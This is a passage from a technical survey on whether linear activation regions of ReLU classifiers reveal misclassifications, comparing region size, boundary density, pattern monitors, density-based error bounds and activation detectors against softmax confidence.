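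The person then ends up looking at individual wrong inputs, much as they would after an ordinary test. The exact method also finds failures that no test input has triggered, but the person may not understand them any better. Monke and colleagues point out that many papers on explanation methods lack user studies, and they have not yet done one for RENTT. A useful study would give one group the exact description and another a list of misclassified inputs, then measure which group better predicts the network's next mistakes.

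## Whether errors gather in particular regions

An exact list of a network's errors requires a rule that gives the correct class for every input. Without such a rule, a decomposition could still help if errors tended to lie in regions that are unusual in some measurable way. We could then find those regions without labels and check the inputs in them first.

Research on this question covers three kinds of input. Ordinary test errors are misclassified inputs from the same source as the training data, such as an untidy 4 that the network classifies as a 9. Unfamiliar inputs, such as a picture of a shoe given to a digit classifier, come from a different source. Adversarial inputs are the slightly altered copies discussed earlier. A property that identifies unfamiliar inputs may be useless for finding ordinary errors.

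### Small regions

Huchette and colleagues summarise two papers from 2020 as finding that networks often classify inputs from larger regions correctly and inputs from smaller regions incorrectly. "Size" here means a number of images. In *Investigating the Compositional Structure Of Deep Neural Networks* (2020), Craighero, Angaroni and colleagues counted how many MNIST images fell into the same group and did not measure the volume of any region. Their companion paper, *Understanding deep learning with activation pattern diagrams* (2020), introduces a way to plot how a network's activation patterns develop during training.

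The algorithm first groups the images by the on/off states of the last hidden layer. If the network predicts more than one class within a group, the algorithm splits that group by the states of the layer before, and continues backwards through the layers as long as splitting makes the predicted classes more uniform. Because it can stop before using every layer, the groups are not the same as activation regions.

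Craighero and colleagues tried this on three networks with five hidden layers and accuracies between 95.8% and 98.3%. The groups contained three to five images on average, though the largest had about 2,000. Most misclassified images were alone in their group, while correctly classified images were typically in much larger ones. Images that a network classified correctly at one point in training and misclassified later also tended to be in small groups.

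These are ordinary errors, probably on training images. The effect looks strong in the plots, but the plots show how often a misclassified image is alone. To find errors, we need to know how often a lone image is misclassified, which can be a very different number. In the most accurate network, the groups averaged about four images, so there were about a quarter as many groups as images. Suppose half of the groups contained a single image. Then 12.5% of all images would be alone, but the network misclassified only 1.7%. Even if every misclassified image were alone, the network would be right about 86% of the lone images. (The half is a guess, since Craighero and colleagues give no figure.)

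The algorithm itself also produces part of the effect. Suppose the network reads a 4 as a 9, and that this image has the same last-layer pattern as many 4s that the network reads correctly. The group contains two predicted classes, so the algorithm splits it, and the misread 4 probably ends up in a small group. Being in a small group may therefore indicate little more than that an image is close to the decision boundary. The gap between the top two class scores indicates this more simply, without any grouping, but Craighero and colleagues did not compare the two. They describe their tests as preliminary.

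The four triangles in the unit square have equal areas, so volume cannot explain why all the errors are in one of them under the rule "class A if $x_1 + x_2$ is above 1.125". Real networks might behave differently. Muthivhi and van Zyl (2026), in *Complexity of Linear Regions in Self-supervised Deep ReLU Networks*, used SplineCam to measure the areas of regions on a plane through three images from different classes. On MNIST, an ordinary classifier was 88% accurate. A network trained with BYOL, a method that learns from altered copies of images instead of labels, was only 68% accurate, and its regions were more than three times as large on average. Larger regions therefore went with lower accuracy, the opposite of what the claim about size suggests. On Fashion-MNIST, though, the most accurate network had larger regions than the ordinary classifier. These comparisons use the ordinary accuracy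 of whole networks, so they don't show which images a given network gets wrong.

Some evidence also comes from deliberately enlarging the regions. Huchette and colleagues describe two projects, one by Croce and colleagues, that penalised a network during training if a region boundary came close to a correctly classified training input. The regions grew and the networks became more robust to adversarial inputs. But the penalty changes the whole network, so this doesn't show that the small regions of a normally trained network contain more errors.

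### Regions with many sides

Gaines and Bi sampled 10,000 training inputs for each of their three networks, which handled digits, CIFAR-10 photographs and house prices, and counted the sides of the regions containing those inputs. These regions tended to have more than $2d$ sides, which is the bound on the average over all regions. The bound is 10 for the digit network, 20 for the photograph network and 16 for the house-price network.

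We cannot yet infer anything about errors from this, because Gaines and Bi did not separate the inputs the networks got right from those they got wrong. The house-price network does not assign classes.

The finding may not depend on training. If we draw random straight lines across a plane, the regions have four sides on average, but the region that contains a given point has about 4.9. This is because a point is more likely to land in a large region, and large regions tend to have more sides. Training inputs could end up in many-sided regions for the same reason. To check this, we could count the sides of regions that contain random points from the same part of the space, or repeat the count in an untrained network. Also, for the photographs and house prices, the comparison regions were mostly the first 8 million that the search reached, and these may not be typical. Gaines and Bi say that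 more work is needed to explain the pattern.

A second observation seems more promising for finding errors. Regions with training data extended to infinity more often than other regions in both classifiers, but less often in the house-price network. Gaines and Bi suggest that a classifier concentrates its complexity between the classes, which leaves much of the data in the outer regions. If so, misclassified inputs should be in bounded regions more often than correctly classified ones, because many errors happen between classes. This would be easy to test because the datasets are already labeled.

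### Places with many boundaries

We can also measure how densely region boundaries are packed around an input. *Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks* (2018) does this along a closed path that starts from a data point and stays close to realistic inputs. It counts how often the activation pattern changes between consecutive, equally spaced points on the path.

Sampling a line at equal steps can miss a narrow region. Gamba, Chmielewski-Anders and colleagues (2022) avoid this in *Are All Linear Regions Created Equal?* by calculating where the line crosses each boundary, as ExactLine does. Their program uses the current region's formulas to find the nearest boundary ahead, steps just past it, recomputes the formulas and repeats. For each image, they took eight copies shifted to different points around a small circle and joined them with straight lines.

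Region boundaries seem to be denser near decision boundaries, at least in some networks. Huchette and colleagues cite a study in which dropout, a training method that randomly switches units off, led to more regions around the decision boundaries. Black and colleagues' comparison of image pairs also suggests a higher density there. The evidence about training data is contradictory. One study in the survey observed region boundaries moving away from the training inputs, while another conjectured that the regions around those inputs shrink.

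Even if the boundaries between linear pieces crowd around the decision boundary, their density would also be high around correctly classified inputs near it. None of these studies compares ordinary errors with correct inputs at a similar distance from the decision boundary. Sotoudeh and Thakur found a higher density on the way to adversarial inputs, but they already had those inputs when they counted, so this does not show that density could be used to find such inputs in advance.

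Wrong labels in the training data give a clearer test, because a network that memorises random labels has to learn a more complicated function. Gamba and colleagues replaced between 20% and 100% of the CIFAR-10 training labels and trained two kinds of network until they fitted every label. They compared each network with one trained on the correct labels, along the same 1,024 paths. With 20% wrong labels, the number of boundaries increased on 95% of the paths in ResNet18, which has skip connections, and on none in VGG8, which doesn't. Whether a high density is a sign of wrong labels or clean ones can therefore depend on the architecture. The paths start from training images in general, so the experiment doesn't show whether the mislabelled images themselves have unusual surroundings.

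### Many regions, nearly the same function

Counting boundaries can mislead because crossing one may hardly change what the network computes. Gamba and colleagues therefore propose a second measure, the absolute deviation. It adds up, over the length of a line, the difference between each class score and a straight-line interpolation between that score's values at the two ends.

We can calculate this for the four-triangle network on the segment that illustrated ExactLine, from $(0.1, 1)$ to $(1, 0.4)$. The score $s$ is $-0.05$ at both ends and 0.31 at the border between the top and right triangles. The interpolation stays at $-0.05$, so the difference forms a triangle 0.36 high and 1.08 long, which gives a deviation of about 0.19. If we change the weight on $h_2$ from $-1$ to $-0.01$, the segment still crosses one boundary and so has the same number of regions, but the score is almost linear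 along it and the deviation falls to about 0.002.

In the trained networks, the two measures were at most weakly related. Their rank correlation across paths ranged from $-0.15$ to 0.27, where 1 would mean that they ranked the paths identically. Unlike density, the deviation increased on nearly every path in both architectures when the networks had to fit wrong labels.

Gamba and colleagues also trained ResNet18 networks with different numbers of units per layer, using training labels of which 20% were wrong. As the networks got larger, the test error fell, rose to a peak at the size where the network could just fit all the labels, and then fell again. The deviation peaked at the same size and then fell along with the test error, while the density kept growing. The largest networks thus had the most regions, but their neighbouring regions were more alike. Using high density as a warning sign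 would have flagged these networks most strongly, even though they made fewer errors than the medium-sized ones.

This is good evidence against density as a measure of ordinary test error for a whole network. It is weaker evidence about individual images, since Gamba and colleagues did not check whether a network is more likely to misclassify an image when the deviation around it is high. They introduced the deviation measure to examine what density does not capture, not to predict errors.

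### Patterns the network never produced in training

An activation pattern can also be unusual because no training input produced it. *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns* (Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka, 2018) describes a monitor that runs alongside a classifier and uses this to flag doubtful predictions.

1. After training, run the training images through the network again. For each class, store the patterns of one late layer for the images that the network classifies correctly.
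2. Add every pattern that differs from a stored one in at most $\gamma$ bits.
3. When a new image arrives, look up its pattern in the set for the predicted class. If it isn't there, raise an alarm.

The monitor has to leave out most layers, because with complete patterns, nearly every new image in a large network would fall in its own region and trigger the alarm. Cheng and colleagues store the patterns in a binary decision diagram, a compact data structure that allows fast lookup but becomes impractical beyond about 200 units. In larger layers, they monitor only the units that most influence the class score.

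They tested the monitor on MNIST, using the 40 units of the last hidden layer, and on German traffic signs. For the traffic signs, they built it only for the stop sign and used a quarter of the units in an 84-unit layer. The table converts their percentages for ordinary errors into numbers of images. The MNIST percentages correspond to 10,000 images, of which the network misclassified 119, and the traffic-sign percentages fit a set of 240 images.

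| Images | Bits allowed to differ ($\gamma$) | Alarms | Alarms that were real errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0 | 766 | 82 (11%) |
| MNIST | 1 | 201 | 44 (22%) |
| MNIST | 2 | 60 | 19 (32%) |
| Stop sign | 0 | 79 | 8 (10%) |
| Stop sign | 1 | 36 | 7 (19%) |
| Stop sign | 2 | 17 | 7 (41%) |
| Stop sign | 3 | 11 | 6 (55%) |

Errors were more common among the digits that raised an alarm. At $\gamma = 2$, the network misclassified 32% of these, compared with 1.2% of all the digits, but the monitor missed 100 of the 119 errors. At $\gamma = 0$, it caught 69% of the errors but raised 684 false alarms. For the stop sign, the highest share of alarms that were errors was 55%, which seems to rest on only 11 alarms. These are results on the validation set, which Cheng and colleagues recommend using to choose $\gamma$, so the chosen setting may do worse on new images.

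At $\gamma = 0$, 37 errors, almost a third of the total, raised no alarm. Each of these misclassified images had exactly the same last-layer pattern as at least one training image that the network had correctly assigned to the predicted class.

The unit square shows how this happens. Under the same rule as before, the network correctly assigns the input $(0.6, 0.45)$ to class B with both units on. It also assigns $(0.9, 0.3)$ to class B with both units on, but this is wrong. If the first input is in the training data, the monitor accepts the second.

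A fair test would compare these alarms with the simplest alternative, which is to flag the same number of images, choosing those with the smallest gap between the top two class scores. Cheng and colleagues do not report this comparison, so we cannot tell whether the patterns contain any information about ordinary errors that the scores do not.

### Unfamiliar inputs

The case for using patterns is stronger for unfamiliar inputs, where the class scores can be badly misleading. In their tutorial *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)*, Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan (2023) gave an MNIST classifier 10,000 pictures of clothing, and it assigned about 4,000 of them to a digit with a probability of at least 95%. But they also showed that dividing all the scores by 3 before the softmax, and rejecting any input whose highest probability is then below 0.6, filters out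 a large share of the clothing without losing performance on the digits. A pattern monitor should therefore have to outperform these corrected scores rather than the raw ones.

In the original monitor, a tiny change to a training image can flip a few bits and set off a false alarm. *Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns* (2020) describes a version that is guaranteed not to raise an alarm for any input within a set distance of the training data. In a laboratory test on a network that plans a vehicle's path from camera images, the false alarm rate was 0.62%. The monitor raised alarms at a substantially higher rate in scenes missing from the training data, such as darkness, a construction site or ice on the track, though an alarm does not mean that the planned path was wrong.

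*Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (Yahiaoui, Daniel and colleagues, March 2026) uses activation patterns only to group the training data. Within each class, it clusters training inputs with similar patterns. The lowest and highest preactivations of every unit in a cluster define a box. A new input's score is the number of units whose preactivations fall outside the best-fitting box of the predicted class. For convolutional networks, the method replaces single units with summaries of each channel (the outputs of one filter across the whole image), such as the fraction of positions where the channel is on.

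The boxes contain information that the activation patterns don't. Suppose a cluster in the right triangle consists of two correctly classified class B inputs, $(0.6, 0.45)$ and $(0.95, 0.15)$. The preactivation of $h_1$ is 0.05 for the first and 0.1 for the second, so the box allows values from 0.05 to 0.1. The misclassified input $(0.9, 0.3)$ has the same activation pattern but a value of 0.2, so it is outside the box. But $(0.58, 0.54)$, which the network classifies correctly, has a value of 0.12 and is outside the box too.

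Yahiaoui and colleagues report that the score separates familiar from unfamiliar images well on OpenOOD, a collection of tests for this purpose. They suggest leaving misclassified training images out of the boxes, since including them could make unfamiliar inputs harder to detect. They did not test whether the score ranks ordinary errors above correct predictions. An untidy 4 that the network reads as a 9 may well fit inside one of the boxes for 9.

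## Estimating an error rate for each region

The most direct evidence about a region is how many of the labelled inputs in it the network misclassifies. *Test Sample Accuracy Scales with Training Sample Density in Neural Networks* (Ji, Pascanu and colleagues, 2022) turns this count into a score for new inputs and compares the score with the network's confidence. Most work on unusual regions lacks this comparison.

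### Too few samples in each region

Suppose region $i$ contains $N_i$ labelled samples and the network misclassifies a fraction $\hat R_i$ of them. The true error rate $R_i$ is the probability that the network misclassifies a new input from the same region. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of independent numbers between 0 and 1, limits how far apart the two can be. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

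$$R_i \le \hat R_i + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2N_i}}.$$

For 95% confidence, $\delta$ is 0.05. With 100 samples in the region, the second term, the margin, is $\sqrt{3.69/200} \approx 0.14$. So even if the network classifies all 100 correctly, we can only conclude that the region's error rate is below 14%. Shrinking the margin to 0.01 takes about 18,400 samples in the region. With a single sample the margin is 1.36, which is uninformative because an error rate cannot exceed 1, and with no samples it is infinite.

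In all but the smallest networks, nearly every image has a region to itself, so most new images fall in regions with no samples. If we ranked new images by this bound, almost all of them would tie for last place.

### Borrowing evidence from similar patterns

Ji and colleagues get around this by estimating each region's error rate with samples from other regions as well, giving more weight to regions with similar activation patterns. They measure similarity by the Hamming distance, the number of bits in which two patterns differ. The weight $k_{ij}$ between regions $i$ and $j$ is largest when their patterns are identical and falls as the distance grows, at a rate set by the parameter $\rho$.

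The weights first give each region a density, which is high if many training samples have similar patterns:

$$P_i = \frac{1}{N U} \sum_j N_j k_{ij}.$$

Here $N$ is the total number of training samples, and the constant $U$ makes the densities of all the patterns add up to 1. A region without samples still has a positive density, because samples in other regions add some weight to it.

Next comes a smoothed error rate. If the network misclassifies $m_j$ of the training samples in region $j$, the smoothed rate for region $i$ is

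$$\hat E_i = \frac{1}{N} \sum_j \frac{m_j k_{ij}}{c_j}, \qquad c_j = \sum_l P_l k_{lj}.$$

The divisor $c_j$ ensures that smoothing only moves errors between regions. If we average the smoothed rates over all regions, weighted by density, we get the network's overall error rate on the training samples.

To find the margin, we need to know how much one sample can matter. The sum $c_j$ includes the term $P_i k_{ij}$, so it is at least that large, and a single misclassified sample adds at most $1/(N P_i)$ to $\hat E_i$. Hoeffding's inequality also covers sums of this kind. The probability that $\hat E_i$ falls short of its expected value $E_i$ by $\varepsilon$ or more is at most

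$$e^{-2N\varepsilon^2 P_i^2},$$

and the same limit applies to overshooting. Setting the two together equal to $\delta$ and solving for $\varepsilon$ gives the final bound:

$$E_i \le \hat E_i + \frac{1}{P_i}\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2N}}.$$

The margin is now finite for every region, and it is large where the density is low.

We can try this on the four-triangle network. Under the rule "class A if $x_1 + x_2$ is above 1.125", the network misclassifies about a quarter of the right triangle and makes no errors in the other three. Suppose there are ten training samples, one of them misclassified, and the weight is 1 for identical patterns, ½ for patterns that differ in one bit and ¼ for patterns that differ in two.

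| Triangle | Pattern | Samples | Errors | Density | Smoothed error rate | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| right | 11 | 4 | 1 | 0.29 | 0.17 | 1.66 |
| top | 10 | 4 | 0 | 0.31 | 0.08 | 1.47 |
| left | 00 | 2 | 0 | 0.22 | 0.04 | 1.98 |
| bottom | 01 | 0 | 0 | 0.18 | 0.08 | 2.50 |

The bottom triangle has no samples, so its estimated error rate of 8% comes from the right triangle next to it. (The true rate is zero.) All the bounds are above 1, so none limits an error rate. The bottom and left triangles have higher bounds than the right one, where all the errors are, because with so few samples the margin matters more than the errors. With 10,000 samples in the same proportions, the right triangle would have the highest bound, 0.22.

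Two features of the derivation weaken the guarantee. First, $E_i$ combines error rates from many regions, so a bad region surrounded by good ones can have a true error rate well above its bound. Second, the proof applies to a network fixed before the samples are drawn, but this network is trained on those samples. Networks usually make errors less often on training data than on new data, so $\hat E_i$ will tend to be too low.

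### Two shortcuts

The formulas use the pattern of every region, but no one can list all the regions of a large image classifier. Ji and colleagues therefore simplify the calculation in two ways.

Each recorded pattern covers only the last layer of ReLUs. The bound still holds, because the proof only requires that every input have exactly one pattern. But inputs with the same last-layer pattern can have different affine maps, so the bound no longer describes the error of a single linear classifier.

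They also treat every string of $M$ bits as a possible pattern, where $M$ is the number of units in that layer. This makes the sums easy. From any string, exactly $\binom{M}{b}$ strings differ in $b$ bits, so if $d(b)$ is the weight at distance $b$,

$$U = \sum_{b=0}^{M} \binom{M}{b}\, d(b).$$

The program adds up $M+1$ terms instead of going through $2^M$ patterns for every sample. A similar counting argument gives the divisors $c_j$ in roughly $N^2 + M^3$ steps.

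The drawback is that impossible patterns receive some of the density. In the earlier example with $h_3$, the patterns 001 and 011 would get a share even though they cannot occur. The proof holds in this case too, because the limit on what one sample can add does not depend on which patterns can occur. But the numbers become meaningless as error rates. A layer of 100 units has about $10^{30}$ bit strings, so each string's share of the density is tiny unless the weights fall off very steeply. Dividing by that share makes the margin enormous, and in practice Ji and colleagues work with the logarithm of the bound.

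The margin divides by a single density, while the smoothed error rate divides by $c_j$, which is far larger because it sums contributions from a huge number of patterns. In a wide layer, the margin should therefore be much larger than the smoothed error rate, and the ranking of new inputs will depend almost entirely on density, whether or not the network classified the nearby training samples correctly. At this scale, the score mostly measures how familiar an input's pattern is, although the method was meant to estimate each region's error rate. Ji and colleagues conclude that the density of training samples is a feasible indicator of reliability.

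Ji and colleagues expect better results if someone finds a practical way to avoid the shortcuts. That seems likely for the impossible patterns but is less clear for the other layers. Early units respond to details such as edges, and counting differences in those could obscure the differences that matter for the class.

### Results on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100

Ji and colleagues tested the score on two image classifiers, VGG16 and ResNet50, each trained separately on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes. They used 42,500 images for training, 7,500 for choosing $\rho$ and $\delta$, and 10,000 for testing, and averaged the results over five training runs. VGG16 was 92% accurate on CIFAR-10 and 70% on CIFAR-100, while ResNet50 was 91% accurate on CIFAR-10 and 73% on CIFAR-100.

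The main measure is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). For ordinary errors, it is the probability that a random misclassified image gets a more suspicious score than a random correctly classified one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

Three of the competing scores use only the class probabilities from the softmax. They are the highest probability, the gap between the top two probabilities, and the entropy, $-\sum_c p_c \ln p_c$, which is low when one class has nearly all the probability and high when several classes share it. Monte Carlo dropout repeats the prediction with random units switched off and measures how much the output varies. The remaining scores are different measures of how far an image is from the training data.

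| Score | CIFAR-10, VGG16 | CIFAR-10, ResNet50 | CIFAR-100, VGG16 | CIFAR-100, ResNet50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ji and colleagues' bound | 0.907 | 0.889 | 0.864 | 0.827 |
| Entropy | 0.914 | 0.890 | 0.856 | 0.859 |
| Highest probability | 0.898 | 0.895 | 0.853 | 0.857 |
| Gap between top two | 0.900 | 0.894 | 0.852 | 0.855 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.845 | 0.868 | 0.828 | 0.841 |
| Distance to clusters | 0.901 | 0.867 | 0.722 | 0.824 |
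| Gaussian process | 0.865 | 0.625 | 0.803 | 0.384 |
| Distance to classes | 0.669 | 0.471 | 0.739 | 0.476 |
| Image density model | 0.520 | 0.577 | 0.622 | 0.630 |

The bound beats entropy for one of the four classifiers, by 0.008, and trails it for the other three, though only by 0.001 and 0.007 on CIFAR-10. Activation patterns therefore contain a good deal of information about ordinary errors, but the class probabilities contain about as much and require no extra work. The patterns beat the distance to clusters every time, which suggests that on/off states can measure familiarity better than some ordinary distances.

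Ji and colleagues also measured selective accuracy, the accuracy on the images that remain after the classifier declines to classify the most suspicious ones. Averaged over all thresholds, using the bound to choose which images to decline raised accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 70% to 90.4% for VGG16 and from 73% to 90.2% for ResNet50. The headline gain of up to 20 percentage points comes from these results. Using entropy instead was slightly worse for VGG16, at 89.5%, and better for ResNet50, at 91.6%.

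On this measure, the bound scores 98.3% for ResNet50 on CIFAR-10 and the highest probability scores 83.2%, but the second figure is probably too low. The network is 91% accurate if it answers every time, so a score with an AUROC of 0.895 should not bring the average down to 83%. A likely explanation is that many of the probabilities round to exactly 1. No threshold can separate those images, so the curve of accuracy against the share of images answered has no left-hand part, and the area under it comes out too small. The AUROC is probably the fairer comparison here. The two measures can also disagree without this rounding, and *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) points out that a higher AUROC does not guarantee a larger area under the accuracy curve.

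Ji and colleagues found that their bound was slightly better than entropy, on average, at detecting unfamiliar inputs. The table shows the AUROC for telling CIFAR-100 images from those of two other collections, including SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers.

| Score | CIFAR-10, VGG16 | CIFAR-10, ResNet50 | SVHN, VGG16 | SVHN, ResNet50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ji and colleagues' bound | 0.738 | 0.750 | 0.797 | 0.807 |
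| Entropy | 0.725 | 0.745 | 0.786 | 0.814 |
| Distance to clusters | 0.639 | 0.754 | 0.561 | 0.810 |
| Distance to classes | 0.627 | 0.513 | 0.833 | 0.579 |

The bound beats entropy in three of the four comparisons, but never by more than 0.013. Its main advantage is that it does reasonably well everywhere, while the two distances are sometimes the best score and sometimes close to useless.

The methods differed more clearly in which unfamiliar images they scored as suspicious. Ji and colleagues gave CIFAR-100 images to a CIFAR-10 network and checked whether the classes that resemble CIFAR-10's, mostly mammals and vehicles, got less suspicious scores. The correlation was 0.51 for the bound, 0.43 for Monte Carlo dropout and 0.25 for entropy. This makes the score easier to interpret, but it can also make errors harder to find. Most of these images have no correct class among the ten, so the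 network is wrong about them however closely they resemble its training classes.

Ji and colleagues mention another advantage of their bound over entropy, which is that it doesn't require the network to output probabilities. It would also work for a network that predicts a price, for example. This doesn't matter for a classifier with a softmax, which already outputs probabilities.

### Differing bits or boundaries crossed

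Ji and colleagues' score uses Hamming distance, which misses repeated crossings of a bent boundary. Gaines and Bi therefore suggest replacing Hamming distance with path length, the number of boundary crossings on the shortest route between two regions.

A network with one input $x$ between 0 and 1 shows the problem. The first layer contains $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$, which is on everywhere except at 0, and $h = \mathrm{ReLU}(x - 0.5)$. The second layer has one unit, $t = \mathrm{ReLU}(x - 2h - 0.25)$. Its preactivation rises until $x = 0.5$ and then falls, so $t$ is on only between 0.25 and 0.75.

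| Interval | $h$ | $t$ | Bits that differ from the first interval | Boundaries crossed from the first interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.25 | off | off | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 to 0.5 | off | on | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 to 0.75 | on | on | 2 | 2 |
| 0.75 to 1 | on | off | 1 | 3 |

The last interval is the farthest from the first in number of boundaries crossed, but its Hamming distance from the first is the same as the second interval's. If we record only the last layer, as Ji and colleagues do, the first and last intervals have the same pattern.

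Gaines and Bi add that if distance were measured by path length, their limit on the graph's diameter would bound the error in terms of the architecture, regardless of the number of inputs. But Hamming distance already has such a limit, because two patterns cannot differ in more bits than the network has units. For four layers of 16 units, the guaranteed limit is 64 for Hamming distance and 83,521 for path length.

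Path length is also much harder to compute. An exact answer requires searching the graph of regions, which is far too large in most networks. The counting shortcut for $U$ would stop working, since the number of regions at a given distance varies from region to region. A practical compromise would be to use ExactLine to count the boundary crossings on the straight line between two inputs. This count is never less than the path length, but it may be greater because a detour can cross fewer boundaries.

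Gaines and Bi did not test whether path length would predict errors better, and the question remains open. It might, because each crossing changes the affine map, so the network may compute quite different functions on two regions separated by many crossings, even if their patterns are nearly the same. On the other hand, two photographs of dogs in different poses may be many crossings apart in image space but switch on almost the same units in the last layer. A score meant to recognise familiar content should treat these as close. In the one-input example, the network produces the same output, $t = 0$, on the first and last intervals, even though they are the farthest apart.

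### Detectors that use activations without regions

Region patterns don't record how strongly each unit responds. Several detectors from 2025 and 2026 use this information instead of the regions, so they show whether a network's internal activations can reveal errors that its output doesn't.

*Detecting Neural Network Failures Through Spectral Analysis of Internal Activations* (Arunan J, 2026) reports the largest improvement. Its method treats the activations at five depths of a ResNet-50 as signals, describes them by their frequencies and other statistics, and trains a second network to recognise failures. *ShiftGuard* (Gogulapati, 2026) uses a much simpler measure, the distance from an image's last hidden activations to the average for the predicted class. *Multi-Layer Confidence Scoring for Detection of Out-of-Distribution Samples* (Capelli, de Souza Rosa and colleagues, 2025) clusters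 the activations of many layers and estimates from each layer which class the image belongs to. It treats an image as suspicious if this sequence of estimates differs from the typical one for the predicted class.

In *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, Shin and Kim (2026) remove the 512 directions in which the last hidden activations vary most. In the remaining directions, they measure the distance from an input to the 100th nearest training image, counting only images that the network correctly assigned to the class it predicts for the input. They combine this distance with the network's highest class probability. They test the method on altered or unusual versions of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes.

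The table compares each detector with the highest class probability on the same images.

| Detector | Classifier | Test images | AUROC of detector | AUROC of highest probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arunan J | ResNet-50 | CIFAR-10 | 0.790 | 0.505 |
| Gogulapati, distance only | ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10 | 0.822 | 0.923 |
| Gogulapati, distance, probability and entropy | ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10 | 0.881 | 0.923 |
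| Capelli and colleagues | VGG16 | CIFAR-100 | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| Capelli and colleagues | ViT-B/16 | CIFAR-100 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Shin and Kim | ViT-B/16 | altered ImageNet | 0.855 | 0.854 |
| Shin and Kim | EfficientNet-B4 | altered ImageNet | 0.841 | 0.832 |

The AUROC of 0.505 in the first row is very hard to believe, because it means that the highest probability was no better than chance at finding errors. Gogulapati got 0.923 with the same measure on the same collection, and Ji and colleagues got 0.895 with another ResNet50. The most likely explanation is a mistake in how Arunan J computed the baselines, six of which scored between 0.50 and 0.56. The average of 0.790 would be clearly worse than a normal baseline of about 0.9.

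That average comes from three very different runs, with AUROCs of 0.500, 0.909 and 0.962. Even the two good results are doubtful, because the failures used for training and those used for testing both come from the validation set. If some images were used for both, the detector could have memorised them. The frequency signal the method is named after is also weak. It was only 1.9% higher for errors on average, and the reported effect size would give an AUROC of about 0.54 if the distributions were bell-shaped. In the one run where Arunan J removed the frequency features, the detector's AUROC rose from 0.909 to 0.958.

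Gogulapati's result is more informative because adding the distance to the probability and entropy made the ranking worse, even though the distance does carry information about errors. The half of the test images ranked most trustworthy contained 8 errors when ranked by entropy and 34 when ranked by the combination. Gogulapati suggests that the way of combining the scores may be to blame, because it lets noise in the distance reorder the many images whose probabilities are all close to 1. The result comes from a single training run with a very basic distance, and a better distance might improve the ranking.

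Capelli and colleagues' detector has a lower AUROC than the highest probability for both classifiers, but it does slightly better when the threshold is set to accept 95% of correctly classified images. At that setting, it accepts 63% of VGG16's errors, compared with 65% for the highest probability. For the vision transformer ViT-B/16, it accepts 55%, compared with 57%. The detector is clearly better on adversarial images. Against two attacks that make the network confidently wrong, its AUROC on VGG16 was 0.78 and 0.79, compared with 0.51 and 0.50 for the highest probability. This makes sense because an attack that targets the output does not necessarily make the earlier layers look normal.

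Shin and Kim's detector is the only method in the table that credibly beats the classifier's highest probability, and its score includes that probability. Across five classifiers and 77 sets of altered images, the combined score was at least as good in 379 of 385 cases and never worse by more than 0.0002. The gains are small, and largest where the probabilities are least reliable. Without the probability, activation-based scores did worse on ViT-B/16. TrustScore, which compares the distances to the predicted class and to the nearest other class, reached 0.826, and a plain nearest-neighbour distance reached 0.494.

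fDBD, a detector based on the distance to the decision boundaries, scored higher than the highest probability alone on corrupted CIFAR-100 images (0.801 against 0.792 for one network and 0.800 against 0.787 for another). But on the altered ImageNet images, it scored lower with ViT-B/16 (0.815 against 0.854).

Shin and Kim argue that training already pushes the information that separates classes into the output, so a distance that measures the same thing is redundant once we know the probability. The probability can miss variation in other directions. Near any one input to ViT-B/16, small changes in 767 of the 768 feature dimensions leave the highest probability almost unchanged. Most of that variation has nothing to do with errors, which would explain why the gain is so small. Their detector also cannot catch an image that looks typical of the wrong class in every respect.

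A detector can look successful just by tracking the network's confidence. *Probing Network Decisions* (Joung, Lee and Choi, 2025) trains a small network to predict from the last hidden activations whether the classifier is right. This detector reaches an AUROC of 0.842 on CIFAR-10, but the paper reports no score based on the classifier's output for comparison. It also found that the detector tends to predict that the classifier is right when the classifier is confident. On Fashion-MNIST, the detector's predictions were correct 92.3% of the time, slightly less often than if it had predicted that the classifier was right on every image.

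*When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (Kalita and Singh, 2026) uses a good test for this problem, comparing only images with a similar gap between the top two class scores. The paper measures how predictions react to small changes in the image instead of using internal activations. Within these groups, how much the scores moved predicted errors with an AUROC of just 0.515, so it added almost nothing. We could test region densities the same way, by taking images with equal entropy and checking whether the network is wrong more often about those with rare activation patterns.

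Grouping images by confidence can also avoid the problem of too few samples per region. Gogulapati sorts images into two groups, those with low enough entropy to accept and the rest. Of 1,000 labelled images kept out of training, the chosen threshold accepted 846, and the classifier got 15 of those wrong. This guarantees, with 95% confidence, an error rate below 4.1% among accepted images, even after allowing for the 315 combinations of score, threshold and sample size considered. The guarantee assumes that new images come from the same source. On the test set, the classifier accepted 85% of the images and got 2.05% of those wrong. If the 1,000 labelled images were instead divided among hundreds of regions, almost none of the regions would have enough for a useful bound.

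## Using activation patterns to generate and choose tests

Activation patterns might also help us decide which inputs to test before anyone relies on the classifier.

The idea comes from software testing. Programmers often measure code coverage, the share of a program's statements that their tests run, because tests can't reveal a bug in a statement they never run. *Towards Understanding Deep Learning Model in Image Recognition via Coverage Test* (2025) applies the same reasoning to networks, on the grounds that the activity of the units should show whether the tests have exercised all the possible cases. Each ReLU acts like an if-statement, so a test that activates a unit for the first time takes a new branch.

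### From single units to combinations of states

Counting lines of code does not work for a network, because nearly every input runs the same lines. *DeepXplore* (2017) therefore introduced neuron coverage, which counts units instead. For a set of tests $T$ and a threshold $\tau$, it is

$$\mathrm{NC}(T) = \frac{\text{number of units whose output exceeds } \tau \text{ for at least one test in } T}{\text{number of units}}.$$

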